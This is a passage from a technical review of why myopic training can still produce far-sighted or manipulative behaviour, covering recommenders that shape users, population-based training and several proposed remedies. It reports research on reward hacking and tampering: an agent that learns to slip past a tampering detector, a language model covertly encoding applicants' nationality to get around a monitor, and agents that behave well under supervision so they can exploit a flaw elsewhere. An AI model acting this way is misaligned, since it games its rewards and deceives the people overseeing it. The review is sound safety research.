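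*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares ways of training a deployed video recommender by reinforcement learning. Training on live user feedback increased time spent in the app by 0.299%, compared with 0.269% for training on a reward model. The report argues that live feedback reduces reward hacking because it directly reflects what users prefer. Live feedback makes it harder for the recommender to exploit errors in a reward model, but the recommender could still increase its reward by changing what users prefer.

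### Field experiments on X

The strongest evidence that a deployed system changes its users comes from X, formerly Twitter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nearly 5,000 people took part, according to Science Media Centre Spain (2026). Gauthier and colleagues found that switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and made political opinions more conservative. For example, people who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important.

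The algorithm also changed what people would see later. Nature Asia reports that users on the algorithmic feed were more likely to follow conservative activists, and that switching the algorithm off had little effect on views or on whom people followed. This persistence may explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects. Such an effect could also last through a long interval between comparisons, unlike the one-step benefits in the unit tests.

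The algorithm may have chosen more engaging posts from the first day, so the experiment doesn't show that the change in users caused the rise in engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking amplified posts hostile to political opponents, and users said these posts made them feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking selected. A ranking based on predicted engagement with each post could produce this pattern without any reward for long-term effects.

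### What researchers have shown and inferred

| System | Changed its users or inputs | Change raised its score | Selection rewarded this | Per-step objective was not enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Reported for ChatGPT users, without a comparison group | Inferred | Inferred; OpenAI did select partly on user signals | Unlikely, since flattery can earn immediate approval |
| Meta's characters | Inputs changed, cause unclear | Not shown | Inferred; Meta did select on a week's use | Not tested |
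| Love reactions | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | No, the reward for each reply was enough |
| Cursor's Composer | Shown for its training data | Shown, by avoiding penalties | Not needed | No, the benefit was immediate |
| X's feed | Shown by random assignment | Not shown | Not studied | Not studied |

No public study appears to show that a deployed system meets all four conditions, or to isolate the outer loop's contribution. The missing evidence is a comparison between selecting versions based on results from users they have shaped and selecting them based on results from users they haven't.

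### An experiment a platform could run

A platform could start by adding one step to an ordinary A/B test. Suppose versions A and B of a recommender each serve a randomly assigned group of users for a month. The platform then switches a random half of each group to the other version for a day. The invented figures below are the percentages of recommendations that users click that day.

| | Version A today | Version B today |
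|---|---|---|
| Users A served last month | 52% | 54% |
| Users B served last month | 47% | 49% |

An ordinary test compares click rates for each version among its own users, finds 52% for A and 49% for B, and keeps A. But B's click rate is 2 points higher than A's when both versions serve the same group, whether that group previously used A or B. A wins only because users who have spent a month with A are 5 points more likely to click than those who have spent it with B, whichever version serves them afterwards. A test on users whom neither version had shaped would probably keep B.

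The 5 points could come from changed tastes or from the departure of people who rarely clicked. Checking how often the remaining users clicked before the test would help separate the two. The novelty of switching versions might also affect clicks, so the platform should include a third group who have seen neither A nor B.

This would show whether one decision rewarded shaping users. Finding out whether repeated selection makes recommenders shape users more would take a longer experiment with three separate selection processes. All three would use the same initial models, per-click training and interval, and would differ only in which versions they copied:

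- **Own users:** the versions that score best on the users they have been serving.
- **Unshaped users:** the versions that score best on users they haven't served.
- **Random:** versions chosen without regard to their score.

After several rounds, the platform would stop training, give the resulting versions to new, randomly assigned users, and measure how much those users changed. If versions from the first process changed users more than versions from the second, the likely reason would be that the first process rewarded versions for users they had shaped. Better prediction would be a less plausible explanation, because the second process also selects for it, probably more strongly. The random process would show how much change per-click training causes without selection.

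The platform would need many users per version, and would have to assign friends to the same version so that one version's effects didn't spread to another's users. If each round took seven weeks, as the experiment on X did, ten rounds would take about 16 months. It would be more practical to start with faster effects, such as changes in which accounts people follow.

The first process might also select for harmful influence, so the platform would need participants' consent and a rule for stopping early. Carroll and colleagues propose screening versions before anyone uses them, using records of past interactions to estimate how the same users' preferences would change under different recommenders. The platform could then exclude versions with large predicted harms.

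## Ways to remove the incentive, and how they fared

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to another copy of the environment before its last action takes effect. Other methods change what the outer loop measures or how the inner loop updates.

### How context swapping works

The method trains N learners in N copies of the environment. At every step, each learner makes an observation, acts, receives its reward and moves on to the next copy in a fixed rotation. With three learners, the rotation looks like this:

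| Step | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | C | A | B |
| 3 | B | C | A |

If A cooperates in copy 1 at the first step of the prisoner's dilemma test, C gets the benefit when it arrives there at the second step. By then A has moved to copy 2, where its reward depends on what B did. Cooperating therefore lowers A's score and raises C's, which makes PBT less likely to copy A. Assortment (ρ) measures how closely the policy that set the current state resembles the one PBT is scoring. Swapping lowers ρ from nearly 1 to about 0, well below the 1/2 required for cooperation in this test.

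Krueger and colleagues recommend making the number of copies, N, larger than the interval between comparisons, T, so that a learner visits each copy at most once per interval. They also assume that the copies don't affect one another. A smaller N would work in the unit tests, because each action there affects only the next step, so a learner returning to a copy would encounter only the effect of the previous learner's last action.

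### Results in the unit tests

Context swapping brought non-myopic behaviour close to the level of learners trained without PBT in both tests. It also worked when the outer loop was a second copy of REINFORCE that summed the last T rewards. At T = 10 without swapping, that sum falls by 4 per unit increase in the probability of defecting. With swapping, it rises by 5 because the later losses fall on other learners, so both loops push the learner towards defection.

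Swapping reduced the number of Q-learners that ended up cooperating most of the time from 10 of 30 to none. A Q-learner comes to prefer cooperation only if its cooperative moves follow cooperation much more often than its defections do. With swapping, the previous move was made by another learner, which does its own random exploration, so this difference mostly disappears.

The one exception was PBT with ten learners and a comparison after every step, which still produced cooperation up to 20% of the time. Krueger and colleagues don't explain this, but a likely reason is that the next learner to enter an environment is often a copy of the last one. Under a fixed rotation, each learner always follows the same other learner. When PBT copies one learner over another at random, the probability that they are neighbours in the rotation is 2/9 in a population of ten, but only 2/99 in a population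 of a hundred.

Suppose five of the ten learners always cooperate and the other five always defect. If the order is random, cooperators earn −0.56 on average and defectors earn 0.06. If all five cooperators are next to each other, most of them follow another cooperator, ρ is 0.6, and cooperators earn −0.2 while defectors earn −0.3. Averaged over all possible orders, ρ is still slightly negative, so clustering could help cooperation only in some runs. Such clustering would also be much rarer in large populations.

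A new random order at every step would break up these clusters. If cooperation persisted anyway, a better explanation might be that PBT sometimes, by chance, fills a small population with copies of one cooperative learner, leaving no defectors for selection to favour.

### Why swapping did not help on the news site

On the simulated news site, context swapping had no noticeable effect on how fast or how far readers changed under PBT. Without PBT, it mainly slowed learning.

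Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies become different over time. The same type of reader might come to prefer sport on one site and politics on another. A recommender's input includes the reader's type but not the site, so its training data contain conflicting clicks. This explains the slower learning, but not why readers changed as much as before.

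Assortment suggests another explanation. With 20 recommenders, each returns to a given site every 20 steps, and all of them influence its readers about equally. A recommender that makes readers more predictable therefore helps its rivals as much as itself, and selection should no longer favour this. But PBT still selects for accurate recommendations, which change readers anyway. If swapping did remove the selection for shaping readers, that selection can't have contributed much to the shift in the original runs.

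Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tested swapping again on a version of the site with ten recommendations per step. Over 100 random seeds, readers' interests at first changed less with swapping than without it, because the recommenders learned more slowly. Later, readers' interests changed more with swapping, because training on varied sites had made the recommenders more accurate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also object that swapping only weakens the incentive, since each recommender eventually returns to readers it has influenced.

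### Scoring learners on inputs they have not influenced

A more direct remedy is to keep training the same and change only the data on which the outer loop compares learners. In the prisoner's dilemma test, PBT could set each learner's state by a coin toss just before the scored move. A learner that cooperates with probability q would then receive an average reward of −q/2, so both loops would favour defection. In the supervised test, PBT could score every learner with the hidden state fixed at 1, where predicting (0, 0) gives the lowest expected loss.

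The learner must not influence its inputs at any point during the evaluation. If the outer loop put each learner in a fresh environment but added up its rewards over ten moves, the learner would set its own state for the last nine, and the sum would again favour cooperation. A news site's recommender starts to influence new visitors with its first recommendation, so a week-long A/B test on new users would still reward a version of the recommender for how it changed them during the week.

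Fixed test data avoid this problem but go out of date, so they can penalise a recommender for adapting to readers who have changed for other reasons. Repeated selection on the same data can also favour learners that happen to suit those examples.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt developed a more general version of this remedy. They call part of an environment "delicate" if it is hard for designers to specify what they want for it and easy for an agent to do harm by deliberately influencing it. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A path-specific objective gives an agent credit for the effects of its actions, except those that pass through the delicate part. To calculate this credit, designers replace the delicate part's value with an estimate of what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action.

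In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long path.

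Removing the agent's incentive to push is different from forbidding it to push. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt also made the agent act at random 10% of the time, so it sometimes pushed the person by accident. After an accidental push, it took the short path, which was now clear. The agent has no reason either to push people or to avoid pushing them. A penalty for pushing would discourage accidental pushes too, but only if the designers had thought of pushing in advance.

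On the news site, they treated readers' interests as delicate and changed only PBT's score. They tried three estimates of what those interests would have been without the recommender's influence:

- readers' original interests
- the interests they would have developed under random recommendations
- a simple rule by which each type's favourite topic gradually becomes more popular

All three reduced the change in interests by the end of training. They had little effect on accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. The second did slightly better than the others.

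This evidence that selecting on influenced readers adds to the shift is better than the original experiment's, because accuracy was similar with and without the new scores. It isn't conclusive, since a score based on original interests also favours recommenders that keep showing people what they used to like.

Some of the shift remained. Even completely random recommendations changed readers' interests, because the simulation makes people more interested in whatever they see. Removing an incentive is therefore enough only if the agent's side effects are harmless. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call this property stability and consider it hard to prove.

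Readers' loyalty was not treated as delicate, and the user base changed as quickly as before. A recommender could still improve its score by driving off readers who are hard to predict. Treating loyalty as delicate would remove that incentive, but it would also remove the incentive to keep readers by serving them well.

The method is harder to use outside a simulation because operators would have to estimate people's preferences and how those preferences would have developed otherwise. Experiments alone generally can't identify such effects over several steps, so the estimates also depend on causal assumptions.

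### Decoupled approval

A zero discount factor doesn't remove the incentive to take an action that immediately inflates its own rating. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by having the agent choose two actions at each step. The agent draws both independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks an overseer to rate the other, called the query. Training uses only this rating.

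Suppose the agent carries out an action that tampers with the rating system and adds 5 to every rating. A good query that deserved 1 now gets 6, and a bad one that deserved 0 gets 5. The difference is still 1, so on average the update still favours the good query. Whether the agent tampers is independent of which action it asks about, so the extra 5 doesn't reinforce tampering.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for tampering that adds the same amount to every rating. They consider this assumption too strong for many real settings, because some actions can specifically raise their own ratings. On the simulated news site, for example, showing people sport makes them rate further sport more highly.

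The method was tested in a three-dimensional game in which agents collect apples. The game stores each rating as the distance between two blocks, so agents can change a rating by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Myopic policy gradient, rating the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
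| Myopic policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Myopic Q-learning, rating the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Myopic Q-learning, decoupled | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from myopic training on approval. Without decoupling, myopic agents moved the blocks when they came across them but didn't seek them out. Decoupling reduced tampering further, in one case to 6%, the same rate as when tampering couldn't affect the agent's rewards. The figures are averages over only two seeds. The simulated overseer was a network trained on the true rewards, and human overseers would find it harder to rate actions whose results they never see.

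Decoupled Q-learning also needs a correction that makes larger updates for actions the agent rarely queries. Without it, tampering rose from 12% to 19%. The correction makes the estimates for all actions change at the same average rate, which is also what stops the cooperation cycle in Banchio and Mantegazza's pricing algorithms. It should therefore make the myopic Q-learner defect in the prisoner's dilemma test, although nobody appears to have tried it.

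The penalty in the second row was meant to forbid tampering, and its detector had been accurate on an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and evaded the detector while tampering in 46% of episodes. A penalty works only as well as its detector, whereas decoupling doesn't require the overseer to recognise tampering. Uesato and colleagues also combined the two by adding the detector to the agent with secure rewards, and tampering fell from 6% to 2%.

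### MONA and the source of approval

MONA, the Google DeepMind method that trains an agent on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, depends heavily on how the overseer decides what to approve. Farquhar and colleagues showed this with simulated loan applications. A language model summarised each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

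Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to covertly encode applicants' nationality in its summaries. For example, when two applicants had the same finances, it described the Welsh applicant's more favourably than the English applicant's. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality did not detect this, and the model's decisions were more accurate than they could have been without the information. Under MONA, the model's decisions were about as accurate as they could be without using nationality. Changing only the nationality on an application greatly reduced the accuracy of the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, but not that of the model trained with MONA.

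Farquhar and colleagues then based the approval on outcomes. A frozen model made a decision from each summary, and its result became the summary's approval score. The agent again learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, although its training was still myopic. They describe a range of ways to produce approval, from an overseer's own prediction to replaying the whole task and rewarding the result, which is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning.

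In a third experiment, *Camera Dropbox*, an agent on a small grid is meant to push only one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn twice the reward. A fully myopic agent trained with approval didn't block the camera, while agents that optimised over more steps did.

Heath (2026) examined the data released from a version with neural-network agents in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. Heath then replaced the perfect approval signal with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and unintended behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent did no reward hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9%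 of the time.

This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned the task has little opportunity to cheat at it. Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. Longer training could improve the agent's performance or bring back the cheating.

Even good approval can limit what an agent achieves. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval reflects how well an expert would do from the resulting state, perfect MONA training does at least as well as the expert. But they doubt it could have produced AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol, which top Go players at first took for a mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that returns the answers the tests expect.

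### Whether the protection survives another outer loop

Each of these methods protects only the comparison or update it changes, so it might stop working when engineers add an outer loop that selects on realised performance. Nobody appears to have tested this.

Context swapping protects only comparisons between learners in the same rotation. Suppose engineers ran twenty rotations of the prisoner's dilemma and kept the one with the highest average reward. All the benefits of cooperation stay within a rotation, so the engineers would keep a rotation whose learners always cooperated, with an average reward of 0, over one whose learners always defected, with an average of −1/2.

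A path-specific objective applies only to the score that uses it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt used one to protect PBT, but an operator might later choose between the finished recommenders by counting a month's clicks. That count would include clicks from readers whose interests the recommenders had changed.

Decoupled approval has a similar weakness. An equal bonus on every rating cancels out when a single agent compares its own actions, but not when an outer loop compares agents. Suppose one agent's actions deserve an average rating of 0.6 and another's deserve 0.5, but the second agent tampers and adds 0.3 to all its ratings. Its recorded average is 0.8, so an outer loop that selected agents by their recorded ratings would copy the second agent. Uesato and colleagues note that meta-learning and optimisers working on several time-scales make it harder to tell what a system is optimising,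 and cite Krueger's work on the problem. They didn't include an outer loop in their experiments.

If an outer loop selected MONA-trained models on outcomes, it would bring back the information that the overseer's approval was meant to exclude. In the programming experiment, where a model wrote tests and then code to pass them, MONA-trained models still tried easy tests during training, but myopic updates gave them no incentive to continue. If PBT ranked the models by total reward, however, it could copy one that happened to write easier tests, because its code would pass more of its tests. To avoid this, the outer loop could score the tests by approval alone and the code on tests from another source.

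*Camera Dropbox* would be an easy place to test this, since its code is public. Researchers could train a population with MONA, vary how often they copy the agents with the highest total reward, and count how many agents learn to block the camera. A second population, selected on approval alone, would show whether selecting on outcomes made the difference. The released MONA agents never blocked the camera in their final results, so PBT might have no camera-blocking agents to copy. The experiment should therefore vary the population size and the amount of noise in the approval as well.

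## Where myopia resides: objective, update rule, training process or learned policy

"Myopic" can describe a system's objective, its update rule, its whole training process or the policy that training produces, and a system can be myopic in one of these respects but far-sighted in another. In the prisoner's dilemma test, three learners had a discount factor of zero and faced the same rewards, but they behaved differently. Plain REINFORCE defected, the Q-learner sometimes cooperated, and REINFORCE under PBT often cooperated.

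### The objective

Demski tried to define myopia using what he called a generalized objective. For every decision n and reward i, it sets a weight for how much reward i should count in decision n. The table shows the weights for the decision at step 2.

| Objective | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 4 | Reward 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute myopia | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Episodic myopia, with three-step episodes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
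| Exponential discounting, γ = 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Hyperbolic discounting | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Absolute myopia is the same as a discount factor of zero. Under episodic myopia, a decision is evaluated on all the rewards in its own episode and none outside it.

Demski suggested calling an objective myopic if it is dynamically inconsistent, meaning that how an agent trades one reward against another depends on when it decides. Suppose an agent with hyperbolic discounting can have a reward of 1 at step 4 or 1.5 at step 5. At step 2 it values these at 0.33 and 0.375, so it plans to wait. At step 4 it values them at 1 and 0.75, so it takes the smaller reward. Exponential discounting never causes this reversal. By this criterion, a learner with γ = 0.01 is not myopic, although it would defect in the prisoner's dilemma test just as a learner with γ = 0 would.

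Demski raised several objections to his own definition. It allows self-fulfilling predictions, because a forecaster that makes its own forecast come true earns the reward for that same decision. It also has to assume that the agent makes each decision taking the others as given. If the agent could coordinate its successive decisions, as if they had been bargained over, it would cooperate in all of them and behave as if it had a single long-run objective. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, even an agent with exponential discounting wants to take both boxes today but prefers to take only one in future.

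Demski also considered defining myopia as a refusal to make certain changes that would benefit some decisions and harm none. The prisoner's dilemma test nearly fits this description, since a learner that switches from always defecting to always cooperating loses 1/2 only on its first move and gains 1/2 on every later one. But he found this definition unsatisfying because it specifies only what a myopic agent fails to do.

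### Long-run consequences inside a one-step reward

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that a reward for the current step can itself encode long-run consequences. Suppose an overseer gives each action a an approval score M(s, a) in state s, and training maximises only the current score. Ngo pointed out that these scores are also the optimal Q-values for an ordinary long-horizon learner with the reward

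R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ·max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the "max" term is the highest score available there. The conversion also works in the other direction. With γ = 0.9, the optimal Q-values for the prisoner's dilemma test are:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1.4 | −1 |
| Cooperate | −0.4 | 0 |

Cooperating now scores 0.4 more than defecting in both rows. If an overseer used these numbers as rewards, plain REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero would learn to cooperate. Its training would be myopic in form, but the overseer would already have accounted for future consequences in the rewards.

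Ngo concluded that myopic training doesn't inherently prevent dangerous long-term behaviour. To train a highly capable agent this way, the overseer has to predict what each action will lead to, and the agent could manipulate those predictions. Ngo imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, which the agent plans to fill with propaganda in favour of AI. The predicted propaganda persuades the overseer, who then approves of the first paragraph.

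One respondent to Ngo agreed that myopic training may not produce myopic thinking, but defended the training because small mistakes in an ordinary reward can make a catastrophic strategy optimal, whereas a person scoring actions directly would probably disapprove of the steps towards it. Ngo answered that people judge most unfamiliar actions by their expected results, so their approval would contain many of the same mistakes. Ngo's equivalence also fails if the agent can tamper with its scores, because a long-horizon agent would seek out states where scores are inflated, while a myopic one would have no incentive to reach them. MONA relies on this difference, although its results also depended on where the approval came from.

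If a one-step reward leaves out later effects, training on it can produce short-sighted behaviour. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes agents trained to restock onions for a business and scored on each morning's decision. The scores rose during training, but the business's net value over 90 days fell. The reward left out links between decisions, such as minimum orders for a shared truck and stock that spoils over several days.

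Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction*, state that step-by-step rewards avoid this problem when, in every situation, every action that maximises the total step reward also leads to the best final outcome. Their agents can consult tools before guessing a hidden answer, but each consultation has a cost, so they must judge whether more evidence is worth it. Models trained on different rewards learned to decide differently, and better-aligned step rewards shifted their decisions accordingly.

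The objective therefore matters, but calling it myopic requires specifying both the discount factor and the source of the rewards.

### The update rule and partial agency

REINFORCE and the Q-learner had the same objective in the prisoner's dilemma test but behaved differently, so the objective can't explain the difference. Krueger and colleagues concluded that a performance measure specifies only the ends a designer wants, and that the choice of algorithm helps specify the means.

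*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) provides clearer evidence for this. It studies agents whose chosen actions sometimes differ from the actions that take effect, for example because a supervisor intervenes. In one environment, an agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality. Completing the task properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, and the agent gets −3. The environment overrides the agent's choice of location 10% of the time.

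Langlois and Everitt trained each algorithm 100 times and got the same policy every time. The average rewards in the table follow from the payoffs.

| Algorithm | Chosen location | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
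| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

An honest policy that chose reality and always completed the task would average 1.8.

The algorithms differ in how they estimate what happens next. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the best next action and that the action will take effect, so it ignores the supervisor. Sarsa, a related method, uses the agent's next action instead. In Virtual Sarsa this is the action the policy would choose, while in Empirical Sarsa it is the action that actually occurs. Empirical Sarsa therefore learns to avoid states where the supervisor will intervene, but not to change the behaviour that triggers the intervention. Evolution strategies compare the total rewards of whole policies, so they can find a policy that behaves well in the simulation in order to exploit the flaw in reality.

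Langlois and Everitt concluded that the result depends on the condition an algorithm satisfies once it has finished learning. Researchers had suspected that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the policy it is following (on-policy) or a different one (off-policy). Langlois and Everitt showed that this distinction doesn't predict the result, because the two versions of Sarsa get different results even though both are on-policy.

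Ignoring a channel of influence can be useful or harmful. In another test, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa didn't disable an off switch, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies did. But Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa also drank whisky that made their later actions partly random, which the other two avoided. An algorithm can also be short-sighted in some respects but not others. Q-learning ignored the supervisor here, but it could cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma test because it treated correlation as causation.

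Demski's *Partial Agency* places such cases in a broader category. A partial agent optimises through some of the channels that could achieve its goals and ignores others. A predictor is a partial agent if it improves its accuracy by updating its beliefs but not by influencing the world. So is a machine that pursues its task without interfering with its off switch. Myopia is the kind of partial agency in which the agent ignores channels that run through the future.

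This raises what Demski called the partial agency paradox. If ignoring a channel lowers performance, a competitor that uses it should eventually win. He tentatively answered that learning needs repeated attempts with feedback, so most learning processes favour partial agency by default. His answer only partly fits outer loops, because PBT also learns from repeated attempts but can reward an influence on the future that the inner loop ignores.

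### The whole training process

PBT changed the behaviour of REINFORCE learners without changing their per-step reward or their inner update rule, which suggests that myopia depends on the training process as a whole. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "incentivized episode" for the period whose consequences training actually pressures a model to optimise. He contrasts it with the "intuitive episode", a natural-seeming unit that developers choose to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

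The period a developer calls an episode can differ from the period over which training optimizes reward. In one of Carlsmith's examples, an agent can either take 1 unit of reward each day or give 10 to the next day's agent. Calling each day an episode doesn't determine whether training will teach the agent to give. In the more familiar case of language models, a developer might call the prediction of a single token an episode, but the standard transformer design lets the computation for one token help with later ones. Training therefore rewards some preparation for future tokens.

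The length of a training run limits how far ahead training can push a model to look. If training lasts from January to July, it can't penalise a model for ignoring what happens in August. To find the actual horizon within that limit, Carlsmith recommends examining the details of the training process and running experiments.

The unit tests show why neither the discount factor nor the scored period is enough to identify the incentivized episode. PBT scored a single reward at T = 1 but could still favour a move for its effect one step later. Context swapping removed most of this pressure without changing the reward or the inner updates.

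The incentivized episode should include a later consequence only if it makes training favour the behaviour that caused it. Later updates can depend on earlier actions without this happening. Carlsmith wondered whether an agent in an unusually good episode might reinforce the cooperative policy that led to it. In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperating does raise the reward at the next update, but on average this doesn't make plain REINFORCE favour cooperation. Repeatedly retraining a lending model likewise doesn't reward it for changing its borrowers.

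Developers could estimate its length with unit tests in which an action lowers the current reward by 1 and raises the reward exactly k steps later by 20. They would put learners through the complete training process, including any selection between versions, and find the largest k at which the learners still took the action. The result would apply only to that type of learner and that size of benefit, since learners might accept a longer delay for a larger benefit.

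Carlsmith notes that researchers who try many training methods and keep the best ones also act as an outer loop. He expects this selection pressure to be weak compared with gradient descent, and thinks it is reasonable to ignore it when estimating how likely training is to produce a scheming model. His argument is less convincing for PBT, which can select far more strongly than people choosing among a handful of versions.

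### Outer and inner alignment failures

Hubinger classes non-myopic behaviour as a failure of either outer alignment, the match between what training rewards and what the designer wants, or inner alignment, the match between what training rewards and what the model pursues. It is an outer alignment failure if PBT rewards performance across episodes and the model becomes non-myopic, and an inner alignment failure if ordinary training rewards only the current episode and the model still becomes non-myopic.

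The division works for PBT only if "what training rewards" includes the effects of selection. In the unit tests with PBT, neither loop explicitly rewarded long-term results, so an audit of the reward function alone would miss this outer alignment failure.

An inner alignment failure needs a different explanation, because training would not have rewarded the longer horizon. Hubinger thought non-myopic agents might be simpler or easier for training to find. For instance, collecting as many stamps as possible may be a simpler goal than collecting as many as possible before midnight.

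### Would gradient descent remove a longer horizon?

Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, questioned whether such an agent would last. A model probably has parameters that control how far ahead it plans. If planning beyond the current episode increases the current loss, gradient descent should keep adjusting those parameters until the model is fully myopic.

Hubinger replied that reinforcement learning usually applies a discount factor only within an episode, with a strict boundary at its end. In the real world, where actions in one episode can affect the next, an agent might naturally keep applying the same discount factor past that boundary. Wei Dai answered that he had been thinking mainly of supervised question-answering systems, which need not have any discount factor within an episode. He expected gradient descent to remove a longer horizon from these systems because it would still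 raise their current loss. Hubinger then asked why designers would not also set the discount factor within each episode to zero, but added that inner alignment could fail in many other ways.

A central question in this disagreement is whether a longer horizon reduces an agent's reward during training. In the button example from *Open Problems with Myopia*, pressing gives an agent +1 now and −10 in the next episode. Suppose a model gives the next episode a weight of w, so it values pressing at 1 − 10w, and an S-shaped function converts that value into its probability of pressing. Training on the current reward always pushes w down, as Wei Dai expected. But the push is about 750 times weaker at w = 0.9 than at w = 0.1, because a model that almost never presses the button gets little feedback about pressing it. If no training episode contains such a button, training doesn't push w down at all.

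In real training, too, gradient descent can remove a longer horizon only if acting on it reduces the model's reward often enough, which never happens when training episodes are independent.

### The learned policy

In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition. Myopic training rewards only short-term results, while myopic cognition is a property of how the trained agent makes decisions. They argue that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it, and they acknowledge that nobody knows exactly what myopic cognition is.

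They describe two ways in which an agent that values only its current reward could still refuse to press the button:

- **Reasoning about similar agents.** The agent expects its predecessor to have reasoned as it does. If it presses, its predecessor probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it probably gets 0.
- **Uncertainty about its position.** Suppose pressing instead costs every agent after step 1,000 a reward of 10. An agent that doesn't know which step it is at will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000.

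To rule this out, Xu and Hubinger suggest a "dumb decision theory" under which an agent always defects against copies of itself, never doubts where it is, and never changes itself into a different kind of agent. Causal decision theory meets some of these requirements, but a causal agent might change itself in this way if it would gain more by doing so.

Even true myopic cognition would not guarantee good behaviour, since an agent could myopically pursue the goal of not pressing the button. Xu and Hubinger note that any sequence of actions is consistent with some myopic goal. Wei Dai argued in the comments on *Partial Agency* that a model that cares only about its current loss might overwrite the computer memory that stores the loss. Hubinger thought this unlikely, because he expected models to learn simpler goals, but he still wanted an agent whose objective concerns only its own output and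 not the output's effects on the world. Demski worried that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output according to its expected effects. Ngo found the same difficulty in approval scores.

### Planners and habits

If an outer loop produces far-sighted behaviour, it isn't clear what kind of policy it has selected. One discussion considered 100 stamp-collecting agents trained by gradient descent, with an outer loop that copies the best 50 over the worst 50 every 50 days. A critic argued that this would produce an agent that repeats behaviour similar to whatever led to stamps in the past, including behaviour whose benefits happened to come later, rather than an agent that tries to maximise stamps.

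Another participant replied that selection would favour planners, because an agent with a model of its environment can change its behaviour as soon as conditions change, while an agent with fixed habits loses reward until training or selection corrects it. The critic answered that planning works well only if the agent estimates value accurately enough, and doubted that it would do so outside toy environments. The other participant thought that agents without a model would make similar errors, and noted that planning systems had outperformed such agents at Go.

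The unit tests can't settle this dispute because their learners have only one or two parameters and can't plan. The results therefore don't show which kind of policy would be favoured by selection if both were available.

A larger experiment could distinguish the two. Researchers could use PBT to train networks on varying payoffs, giving the networks a description of the payoffs each time. They would then give the trained networks a description of a new game in which cooperating lowers the next reward. A policy that planned for later reward should stop cooperating immediately, while one that had only learned a habit should continue. The new payoffs would have to differ enough from the training examples that a network couldn't succeed by memorising a rule for each description.

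### Reward-seeking within and beyond an episode

In 2026, researchers asked a similar question about language models that pursue reward itself. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour in which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The model may pursue approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

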